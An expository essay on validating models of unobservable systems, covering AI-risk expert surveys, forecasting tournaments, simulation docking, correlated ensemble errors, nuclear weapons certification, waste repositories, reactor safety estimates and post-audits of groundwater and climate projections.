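For every quantity, the experts state the lowest and highest plausible values, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Thinking about the extremes before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

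Discussion is good at resolving disagreements that are only about wording. One expert may count the gas store's alarm as failing only if it stays silent, while another also counts alarms that nobody hears, and they can settle this quickly. But discussion also makes the estimates less independent, so six similar answers in the second round, after discussion, are weaker evidence than six in the first. A team should therefore keep the answers from both rounds.

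Murray and colleagues report that IDEA can also take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single model, and that few people know both AI and the field in question. They add that agreement between independent experts cannot rule out that both are wrong.

### What 272 experts agreed on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, held in late 2025. The experts included academics, policymakers, company staff and researchers from government safety institutes. For each of 24 risks, they were asked to divide 100% among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

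The experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks an average probability of at least 10% of being catastrophic, assuming organisations and governments took no additional measures against them. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%).

This interval shows how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not the range in which the true risk probably lies. Surveying four times as many experts would make it about half as wide, even if they all made the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that the figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

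Publicity for the project did not always keep this caution. According to a headline on its website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, although the text below attributes this to the experts. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), a researcher says that, unless something changes, "this is at least a 10 per cent chance" of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

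The experts may have had different harms in mind. One could give 10% because she expects huge financial losses, another because he expects mass deaths, and the average would hide the difference. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They also asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, although their scale of harms had no category for them. Experts still gave ratings, but several explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a view of the risk's importance.

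The 24 estimates can't simply be combined, either, because the categories overlap. AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in five years and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 85%. With overlapping categories, it could be much lower.

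The study is good evidence of which risks worry experts in the field, which is useful to anyone deciding what to investigate first. It does not show whether the experts are right, and more rounds of discussion would not show this either, because that requires comparing forecasts with what actually happens.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do so. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022 to collect forecasts of threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were either experts on a relevant subject or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They answered questions about both the next few years and the year 2100.

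| Median estimate for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. They discussed their reasons for four months and could earn money by persuading others, but neither side materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, particularly when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the next few years.

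Selection may explain part of the gap. Commenters on the announcement, quoting the full report, point out that about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts may agree with one another partly because they have read and discussed the same arguments, which is again the problem of shared training.

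The form of the question can also affect the answers. In a survey of the public, people estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they had to answer in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought this probably affected the tournament's participants less, but gave no measurements.

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

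Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the Olympiad and three other tests of AI, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

This does not show that the experts are also more trustworthy on the risk of an AI catastrophe, since AI can progress quickly without causing one. The experts also did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A general tendency to expect fast technical progress would explain both results, and it would have made the experts' AI forecasts more accurate whether or not they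 understood AI better.

The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy so far correlated with their estimates of the long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the best short-term forecasters had clustered around 1% or 10%, there would have been some reason to prefer that figure, but the results so far give no reason to prefer either.

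This may be because the short-term questions tested a different skill. Many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so participants could score well by expecting little to change. That assumption is sensible over two or three years, but it doesn't help much in judging whether something unprecedented will happen by 2100. With only 38 questions, the institute could also have missed a weak connection. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030.

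In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all AI experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The answers cannot show who is right about 2100, but the participants have at least said in advance which events should change their minds.

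## What does agreement between models show?

Two models can agree and both be wrong, as can two experts who learned about an alarm from the same manual. But comparison with another model is the only objective test in Sargent's table for a system that nobody can observe. Sargent says modellers can compare simple cases of a simulation with a known mathematical solution, or compare the simulation with another that has already been validated.

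### Cases with a known answer

Many simulations have special cases that are simple enough to solve on paper. Suppose customers arrive at a shop at random, eight an hour on average, and a single assistant can serve ten an hour. If service times follow an exponential distribution, queueing theory gives an average of exactly four customers in the shop. A supermarket simulation with one till open and the same rates should settle at the same average.

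Suppose the modellers add power cuts to the gas-store simulation. If power cuts cause none of the leaks, the disaster rate should still be 0.001 a year. If they cause all of the leaks, the alarm never sounds and the rate should be 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 a year. The second case is the better test, because a program that ignored power cuts would pass the first. Neither case shows what share of leaks power cuts really cause, so both are mainly checks on the program.

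### One simulation as the reference for another

If a problem cannot be solved on paper, modellers can run two simulations many times each and compare their averages. The difference between the averages only needs to lie within the acceptable range of accuracy. Sargent's interval hypothesis test checks for this, whereas an ordinary statistical test checks whether the averages are equal.

Sargent and colleagues demonstrate the test on two simulated networks of paths, one standing in for the system and the other for its model, so the example also shows how to test one model against another. The output is the average time taken to cross the network, and the acceptable difference is 0.75 in either direction. They ran the "system" 20 times and the model 25 times, and the model's average was 0.68 lower. That is within the acceptable range, but the test rejected the model because, at their chosen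 level of risk, it accepts only differences of up to 0.627.

The rejection was correct, since the true difference was 0.87, but it was also partly luck. The variation between runs suggests that a test with so few runs would wrongly accept this model about 31% of the time. When Sargent and colleagues allowed the model to be up to 1.00 too low, the model passed on the same data. That result was also correct, but the chance of passing was only about 50%.

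More runs would reduce these risks and usually take little computing time, but they cannot reveal errors in the reference. A model's error is at most its difference from the reference plus the reference's own error. Suppose a consultant builds a second model of the gas store, and it gives 0.0011 disasters a year where the first gave 0.001. If the insurer knew that the consultant's figure was within 0.0001 of the truth, the first model would be within 0.0002 of it, which is close enough for the premium. But if both models omit the power cuts and the true rate is 0.0048, both figures are far too low even though they nearly agree.

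This is why Sargent wants the reference model to be valid itself. If nobody can observe the system, the reference model usually has to be validated without observations too.

The reference model may also cover only part of the output. *Model alignment of anthrax attack simulations* (2004) compares BioWar, which simulates individual people, with a simpler epidemiological model of how the disease progresses. BioWar's population-level results were close to those of the simpler model. The comparison does not check the results that BioWar can produce and the simpler model cannot.

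### Docking two models of culture

Comparing two models in detail can reveal differences that their builders did not know about. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) called this "docking", after the docking of two different spacecraft. They tested whether Sugarscape, a large simulation of an artificial society, could reproduce the results of Axelrod's small model of how culture spreads.

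Axelrod's model is a square grid of villages, each with several cultural attributes, such as a language or a style of dress. A randomly chosen village may copy an attribute from a neighbour, and is more likely to do so the more alike the two already are. A run ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. Axelrod's most surprising result was that, as the grid gets larger, the number of cultural regions left at the end of a run first rises and then falls.

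Sugarscape's inhabitants also move, eat, trade and fight. To align the models, the team switched these activities off, put one inhabitant on every cell, added edges to the grid and replaced Sugarscape's rule for cultural change with Axelrod's. They left one difference, in how turns were assigned, because it seemed small. Axelrod's program picked a village at random for each turn, so one village could have several turns before another had any. Sugarscape gave every inhabitant one turn per round, in random order.

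Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. The exception was the grid of 20 by 20 villages, where Axelrod's model produced an average of 16.25 regions and Sugarscape 9.23. The team traced this difference to the order of turns. After they changed Sugarscape to use Axelrod's method, its average rose to 14.8 and none of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference.

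While preparing the results for publication, Axtell had noticed another difference. In Axelrod's model the active village changed, whereas in Sugarscape its neighbour did. This matters at the edges of the grid, where villages have fewer neighbours. Axelrod's written description also left several points unclear, and the team needed a meeting to settle them. Aligning and testing the models, including some further experiments, took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours.

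The study distinguishes three standards of agreement. Two models may produce identical numbers, statistically indistinguishable distributions, or only the same pattern, such as a rise followed by a fall. Sugarscape reproduced the pattern even before the correction.

Axtell and colleagues point out a problem with the second standard. A test for a difference is less likely to find one in a small sample, so a team that wants its models to agree has a reason to do few runs. In one of Axtell and colleagues' own comparisons, with ten runs of each model, the averages were 3.2 and 5.3 regions, but the test found no significant difference. Sargent's later test reduces the incentive to do few runs. In the network example, a model whose error was exactly at the limit would have a 40% chance of passing, however few runs the team did.

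The team had given Sugarscape Axelrod's rule, which largely guaranteed that the models would agree. Their agreement is good evidence that both programs implement the rule correctly, but it is not evidence about real villages. It also covers only the cases the team ran, and Tolk and colleagues note that no general algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

The team arguably learned more when they made the models different again. On a 10 by 10 grid, Sugarscape had produced an average of about 21 cultures. The average fell to 1.1 when the inhabitants could move around, and all ten runs ended with a single culture when the program paired inhabitants at random regardless of location. Lasting diversity therefore depends on the assumption that completely different neighbours never influence each other, which researchers could try to check in real societies.

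### What shared errors do to an average

Modellers who have several models often average them in the hope that the errors will cancel out. How well this works depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose that *n* models have errors with the same variance *s*², and that the errors of any two models have the correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

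*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

If the errors of *n* models each have variance *s*² and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the error of the models' average has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. If the errors were independent, it would be *s*²/*n*. Averaging the *n* models therefore reduces the variance only as much as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent models.

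| Correlation of errors | Worth of 10 models | Worth of 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Another 90 models would add almost nothing at a correlation of 0.5, because averaging removes only the errors that the models do not share.

Shared errors also make the models look more accurate than they are. Models differ only through the errors they don't share, so the variance between them is about (1 − *r*)*s*², not *s*². Using the spread of the ten models to estimate the standard deviation of their average, as if they were independent, would give 0.22*s*. The correct value is 0.74*s*, more than three times as much.

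Models may give similar results because their errors are small or because their errors are nearly the same. The results alone cannot show which, so one also needs data from the system or knowledge of how the models were built.

Language models can behave similarly. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) reports that sixteen AI models, asked about fifteen short cases, gave answers about as varied as those of 1.7 independent voices. Repeated runs of a single model were equivalent to 1.4 voices. The cases had no uniquely correct answer, so these figures measure similarity rather than shared error.

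### Climate models and their relatives

Climate science has the most experience with this problem. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations of the same scenarios from research centres around the world. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes are available. Studies have often found that the average of such a group, or ensemble, matches past observations better than single models do. But the ensemble consists of whatever the centres were able to contribute, and was not designed to be a representative sample of possible models. Some newer centres run adapted versions of existing models.

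Many climate models are related. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) found strong similarities between models from the same institution, models using versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model. *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma, 2023) traced the ancestry of the models' code and identified 12 main families, whose members often have similar climate properties. Kuma's family tree covers 167 models, 114 of them from CMIP, according to Eos.

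Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, questioned the usual assumption that different models provide independent information. In his thesis, *On the effective number of climate models*, Pennell (2010) concluded that even models from different centres provide overlapping information, because all the models have some similarities. Counting each centre or family once would therefore not fully correct for the overlap. Even if the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, 24 models provide about as much information as seven independent ones.

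The choice of models can change a projection considerably. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimates the probability that warming will exceed 2 °C under a moderate-emissions scenario as 72% with 13 selected models and 85% with all 24 that had the necessary data. The paper treats this difference as a warning about dependence between models, because the larger group adds variants of models already in the smaller one. But the larger group also adds other models, so duplication may not explain the whole difference.

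New models do not necessarily provide an independent test of old results. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) points out that a centre may keep much of its code from one CMIP generation to the next. But many centres were rewriting their treatment of clouds, so the newer models provide a more independent test in that respect.

### Can weighting remove the dependence?

Climate scientists used to give every model the same weight. According to *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026), it is now widely accepted that weights should reflect each model's performance and independence. One common method treats models as dependent if their output is similar. This is practical because the output is always available, while details of the code often are not. But two independent models that are both right would also give similar output,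 and the method would reduce their weights.

Grusdt and colleagues compare weighting models by their individual performance with choosing weights that make the ensemble average fit the observations. Suppose models A and B are identical and give a temperature of 3 degrees, model C gives 5, and the measured temperature is 4. All three are wrong by one degree, so weights based only on individual performance are equal and the average is 3.67. If the modellers fit the average instead, A and B together get half the weight and the average is 4, and adding another copy of A would not change that.

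The second method can make the result look too certain, because averages vary less than the models themselves. Grusdt and colleagues illustrate this with 38 artificial models whose results have a standard deviation of about 1. The seemingly neutral starting assumption that all possible sets of weights are equally likely gives weighted averages with a standard deviation of only about 0.16, before the modellers have used any observations. They recommend a starting assumption that favours more unequal weights, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.7.

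Weights that suit one quantity may also be wrong for another. McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu found in *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* that giving less weight to models that warm too much reduced errors in temperature projections for most regions. But they warn that weighting by temperature alone can produce unreliable climate projections.

Modellers of the gas store could not use either method on the disaster rate, because they have no observed rate to fit. A weighted average also cannot lie outside the range of the models' estimates. If every model of the store omits power cuts and gives about 0.001, no set of weights will produce 0.0048.

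### Levins's "independent lies"

Philosophers have argued about whether agreement can count as evidence when all the models are false. In 1966, the ecologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He proposed studying a problem with several models that make different simplifications. He called a result robust if all the models led to it, and thought such a result was less likely to depend on any one simplification.

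In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to treating agreement between models as evidence that a result is true. If we know that one of the models is true, any result they all share must be true. But if all of them are false, or we don't know whether any is true, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence for the result. The models may agree because they share a false assumption. Orzack and Sober also asked what it means for models to be independent, since models of the same thing nearly always have something in common.

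Levins replied that the models are meant to share a core of plausible assumptions and differ in the others. If we have tried every reasonable choice of those other assumptions and the result follows each time, it follows from the core alone.

In 2006, Michael Weisberg wrote that such a comparison shows that if a real system has the structure the models share, and nothing else interferes, the result will occur. For example, in a range of predator-prey models, a poison that kills both species at the same rate raises the ratio of prey to predators, because the predators also lose food. Whether this happens in a particular field depends on whether the animals there interact as the models assume, which ecologists have to find out by other means.

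Orzack and Sober seem right that agreement alone cannot replace evidence about the system. Weisberg's version is still useful, because people can often investigate an assumption when they cannot observe the outcome. Suppose five teams model the gas store with different patterns of leaks and wind, and all get about 0.001 disasters a year. All five models assume that the alarm fails independently of the cause of the leak. The agreement shows that the patterns hardly affect the estimate, so the council should spend its money on investigating the alarm.

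Agreement is stronger evidence if the models would probably have disagreed if the result were wrong. Five teams that all took the 5% failure rate from the same manufacturer would have agreed even if that rate was wrong. If one team had instead used records of real leaks at similar stores, an error in the manufacturer's figure would probably have made that team's result differ from the others.

### What disagreement reveals

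If two models disagree about the same quantity, at least one must be wrong by at least half the difference. Suppose the team with the records finds that alarms failed in 24% of real leaks, so its model gives 0.0048 disasters a year instead of 0.001. The models differ by 0.0038, so even without data on disasters, we can conclude that at least one is wrong by at least 0.0019, more than nine times the error the insurer can tolerate.

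The teams can then look for the cause as Axtell and colleagues did, by making the models more alike one part at a time. Once both models use the same failure rate for the alarm, the difference disappears, and the teams can ask why alarms fail so much more often in real leaks than on the test bench. Katzenberger and colleagues describe a comparison of several models' forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, in which some forecasts differed from the rest. Researchers traced the problem to a previously unknown fault in a reconstruction of past weather that the forecasts relied on.

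Until the teams find out why the two models disagree, averaging them would only hide the disagreement. Tolk and colleagues prefer to show the results side by side, as forecasters do when they draw several predicted hurricane tracks on one map. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a similar proposal for climate policy, which is to keep several credible models and choose a policy knowing that any of them may be correct. The council could decide about the gas store this way because both rates are below its limit, but the insurer would have to charge almost five times as much under one model as under the other.

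## What can partial or later observation show?

The teams that disagree about the gas store's alarm can cut the power during an alarm test and find out in an afternoon whether the alarm still sounds, without waiting for a disaster. This is partial validation, the testing of single parts or assumptions of a model when nobody can test the whole.

Partial validation can be much faster than waiting for the outcome. Suppose staff test the alarm 100 times and it fails five times. The true failure rate is then probably between 1.6% and 11.3% (the 95% interval). If the figures for leaks and wind are right, disasters happen between 0.0003 and 0.0023 times a year, well below the council's limit of 0.01. Counting disasters would take centuries to establish this.

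But the council needs the model to estimate the disaster rate from the test results. It has to assume that the alarm works as well in a real leak as in a test, that multiplying the three numbers is correct, and that gas has no other route into the town. More tests of the same kind would not check these assumptions. Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation*, describe validation as a gradual build-up of trust in which an experiment counts for more if it is new rather than redundant. By that standard, after a hundred tests with the power on, a first test with the power off is worth more than another of the same kind.

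### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, but the directors of its three weapons laboratories must still report every year whether the weapons are safe and reliable. TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing* reports that they did so again in 2026, relying on non-explosive tests, of which the Energy Department carries out more than a thousand a year. In October 2025, President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume, but the government had not decided by March what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026).

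The laboratories can test some parts of a weapon more fully than others. Sandia is responsible for components such as the firing electronics, and can usually test enough complete components for statistical analysis. Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear explosive, can do experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They can then compare their simulations with the results and with archived data from about 1,000 underground tests.

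The archive of nuclear tests is less informative than one might expect from its size. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, reviewed the laboratories' methods for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They found that few tests covered any given function of a given type of weapon, and that the instruments mostly recorded overall results, such as the energy released. They judged that the archive could not support a confident statistical analysis and that new tests would not change this.

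The laboratories therefore rely on a method that needs less data. They began developing it in 2001, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. They divide the explosion into stages and identify "gates", conditions that each stage must meet for the weapon to work.

Eardley and colleagues use a petrol engine to explain a gate. A spark has to reach a minimum energy to ignite the fuel, but above that minimum its energy makes almost no difference to the energy released. An engineer who knows the spark is far above the minimum can therefore ignore a small error in the model of the spark.

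For each gate, the laboratories compare the margin *M*, the distance between the expected value and the threshold, with the uncertainty *U*. The National Academies' *Overview* of the method gives the example of a detonator that needs 100 volts, give or take 5. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts and the uncertainties add up to 15, so

*M* / *U* = 50 / 15 ≈ 3.3.

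Even in the worst case, the system supplies 140 volts and the detonator needs 105, which leaves 35 volts to spare. If *M*/*U* were below 1, the system would fail in the worst case.

This ratio has no fixed meaning unless people agree on how to calculate it. Eardley and colleagues subtract the uncertainty before stating the margin, which would give the same detonator a ratio of 35 / 15, or 2.3. If the 5 and 10 volts were standard deviations of independent errors, the combined uncertainty would be √(5² + 10²) ≈ 11 volts and the ratio about 4.5. But those figures would then no longer describe a worst case, because a normally distributed threshold has a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation above its mean. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* reports that the laboratories had not agreed whether an uncertainty meant one standard deviation or two.

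The source of the uncertainty matters too. The same chapter compares two situations in which a device has a 90% chance of working. In the first, one device in ten has a manufacturing defect, so using two devices gives a 99% chance that at least one works. In the second, all devices are alike, and there is a 10% chance that they all fail because somebody has misjudged a property of the material, so adding a second device leaves the chance at 90%.

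A large margin can protect a decision even from an error that nobody has found. The council's decision has a larger margin than the insurer's, so the overlooked power cuts at the gas store matter more to the insurer.

### The step from tested parts to an untested explosion

The National Academies committee that evaluated the method in 2007 and 2008 considered it sound and valuable, but held that it cannot certify a warhead on its own. Much of its criticism concerned *U*. The laboratories mostly estimated uncertainty by varying their codes' inputs and measuring how much the output changed. This assumes that an imperfect code responds to such changes as a real weapon would. Varying the inputs also cannot reveal a process that the code omits, like the power cuts at the gas store.

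The codes also contained four adjustable parameters, which the laboratories call "knobs", in place of physics that nobody understood in detail. Users set the knobs to match data from past tests. The committee called the knobs the largest gap in the scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion. A knob that makes the code fit an old test may be correcting for a different error, and may then be wrong for a weapon that differs from the one tested.

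The laboratories have to infer from all this that a complete weapon would work today. The National Academies concede that it is unclear how to estimate a code's error for an experiment nobody has done, however many past experiments the code has matched. Someone has to judge how similar the new case is to the old ones. That judgment gets harder as repairs accumulate, because each one may take a warhead a little further from the design that was originally exploded.

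Dividing the process into gates introduces its own assumptions. A stage that barely passes its gate may affect the next one, so the laboratories also have to test the connections between stages. They often simulated a weapon's two main stages separately, so variations in the first did not carry over to the second unless a designer put them in. The committee also found the list of gates incomplete. According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, in 2007 the laboratories explicitly applied the method to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed was most important.

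Since so much depends on the experts' judgement, Eardley and colleagues proposed measuring it by counting the tests that had surprised the people who planned them, either because the yield was not what they expected or because a nuclear explosion occurred when nobody expected one. After informal conversations at the laboratories, they estimated that there had been about 24 such surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%. They had not gone through the records, and suggested that an independent historian should.

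This figure may be too high for today's weapons, because their designers analysed them more carefully than earlier ones and because some of the tests deliberately explored unfamiliar conditions. But the designers of those tests could also learn from the previous explosion, which nobody has been able to do since 1992. Even a rough record is more useful than none. Eardley and colleagues recall that NASA once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at 1 in 100,000, while the actual rate was between 1 and 2 in 100.

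### Laboratory tests and ore bodies for nuclear waste

Modellers of nuclear waste repositories have no records from earlier repositories that ran for 10,000 years. They can test how fast metal corrodes, how strongly clay holds uranium, and how water moves through a block of rock, but it is difficult to extrapolate from these tests over such a long period. If the wall of a waste canister thins by a thousandth of a millimetre a year, a one-year test would have to detect that loss, which would add up to a centimetre over 10,000 years. The test would also not show whether the water would become more corrosive after 500 years.

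Beck and colleagues point out that the further a prediction goes beyond observed conditions, the more people depend on a model to make it, and the harder the model is to validate. They thought the problem remained "as intractable as ever" in the field of waste repositories, despite years of attention.

Natural analogues, which are sites where natural processes resemble those in a repository, provide evidence over periods too long for laboratory tests. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium deposits sustained nuclear chain reactions about two billion years ago, and much of the resulting material has stayed close to where it formed. At Cigar Lake in Canada, a rich uranium ore surrounded by clay has lain more than 400 metres underground for over a billion years, with hardly any trace at the surface.

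Natural ore bodies show that rock and clay can hold radioactive material for a very long time. They don't show how often this happens, because geologists find the ore bodies that survived and not the ones that water carried away. Researchers also have to reconstruct each site's original conditions, and the sites lack the steel canisters and tunnels of a nuclear waste repository.

INTRAVAL, an international project that ran from 1987 to 1993, used such evidence to test models of how groundwater carries radioactive substances. Teams from about a dozen countries modelled the same laboratory and field experiments and natural analogues. In one field experiment, near Las Cruces in New Mexico, researchers watered a strip of dry soil and measured how the water and dissolved tracers spread. Some teams made predictions before they saw the measurements, which is a stronger test than fitting a model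 afterwards.

In several of the INTRAVAL cases, models that assumed different processes fitted the data about equally well. Whether a tracer sticks to the surface of a crack or seeps into the rock beside it may make little difference over a few metres and months, but the two processes could lead to very different predictions over thousands of years. To apply the results of these experiments to a repository, modellers have to assume that the processes that matter at a small scale also dominate at a large one, that the heat of the waste does not change them, and that the rock between the boreholes resembles the rock they pass through.

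*Reasonable expectation*, a section of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for the Yucca Mountain repository, requires less than absolute proof because uncertainty about long-term performance makes such proof impossible. But it does not allow modellers to leave out important parameters just because they are hard to quantify. Modellers who use *M*/*U* face the same temptation, since leaving an uncertainty out of *U* makes the ratio look better.

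### The Reactor Safety Study and later accidents

People used some models before they had observations to check them against. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear power station. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT published it in 1975 for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No commercial reactor of the kind it covered had then suffered a core meltdown, so the team calculated the probability of one from the probabilities of smaller events, as in the gas-store model. They started from events such as a broken pipe, traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and calculated the chance of each failure from data on pumps, valves and other components.

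The study estimated one core meltdown in 20,000 years of operating a reactor. With 100 reactors, that would be one in 200 years.

In 1978, a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the commission. The group approved of the general method and wanted regulators to use it more. But it criticised the data and the statistics, and concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

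If the estimate were right, one such meltdown in the American record would not be very surprising. American power reactors have now run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years, with no other meltdown on that scale since 1979, and the estimate implies about a 22% chance of at least one in that time. The implied chance was only about 2.5% for the roughly 500 reactor-years up to the 1979 accident, which makes the accident look like a refutation, but a count that stops right after an accident exaggerates the risk.

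The worldwide record depends even more on what we count. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies one expected meltdown. Severe accidents have occurred at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down.

| What counts | Number | Chance of at least that many if one is expected |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 3 | 8% |
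| Reactors with a meltdown | 5 | 0.4% |

The second calculation treats the meltdowns as independent, but one tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. Counting accidents avoids this mistake but doesn't account for the possibility of losing several reactors at one site. Some people would also leave out Chernobyl, whose design differed greatly from the two American reactors in the study. Others would add earlier accidents in which some fuel melted in small or experimental reactors.

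Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years are compatible, at the 95% level, with any rate between about one per 2,300 reactor-years and one per 32,000. The study's figure is inside this range, near the optimistic end. But the rate has probably changed over time, since operators changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island. Half a century of observation has therefore not settled whether the figure was right, but it supports the Lewis group's view that it was very uncertain.

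The study's analysis of how accidents happen is easier to assess. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that smaller leaks, equipment failures and human errors contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. This was the kind of accident the study had emphasized, even if its probability was uncertain. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the external power supply and the tsunami then flooded the emergency generators, a common-cause failure like the power cut at the gas store.

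### Groundwater predictions and surprises

Groundwater models have a less encouraging record, and they matter for repositories because groundwater is the most likely way for buried waste to reach people. Bredehoeft's *The conceptualization model problem* (2005) collects cases, which he calls "surprises", in which new data invalidated the prevailing conceptual model. Surprises occurred in 20–30% of the model analyses he considered, though he described the data behind this figure as limited.

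If the surprise rate were 25% and surprises were independent, the chance that none of three models of different sites would have a surprise would be 0.75³, or about 42%. The rate covers only errors that somebody discovered, so it excludes wrong models of places where nobody drilled another borehole.

Later observations can contradict a model even if it fits past measurements well. In *From Models to Performance Assessment*, Bredehoeft (2003) warned that modellers can often adjust a wrong or incomplete conceptual model until it fits adequately.

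A few researchers have compared old forecasts with what happened, a check hydrologists call a post-audit. In 1986, the hydrologist Leonard Konikow did this for a model of two river basins in central Arizona. The modellers had adjusted it to fit about 40 years of records, then used it to predict how far the water table would fall over the next ten years. The predictions were poor, and wrong assumptions about how much water people would pump explained only part of the error.

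Mary Anderson and William Woessner reviewed a handful of post-audits in 1992 and found the same two problems, wrong conceptual models and wrong assumptions about future conditions such as pumping. Better parameter values would not have fixed either problem. The only remedies Bredehoeft recommends begin with collecting as much data as possible by every applicable method, since a different kind of measurement is more likely to expose a wrong conceptual model than more measurements of the same kind.

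### Seventeen climate projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures measured after each was published. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming.

A climate projection can be wrong because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers assumed the wrong emissions. Hausfather and colleagues separated these two errors by dividing each model's warming by the change in forcing, the extra energy the atmosphere traps per square metre. Suppose a model predicted 0.9 °C of warming from an extra 1.5 watts per square metre, and the real figures were 0.6 °C and 1.0 watt. The projection was 50% too warm, but both the model and the real climate warmed by 0.6 °C per watt, so the model's physics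 passes the test.

With this correction, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. The best-known example is James Hansen's middle scenario of 1988, which predicted too much warming, mostly because it assumed that methane and the gases that damage the ozone layer would increase faster than they did. Governments had agreed to limit the ozone-damaging gases in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later tightened the limits.

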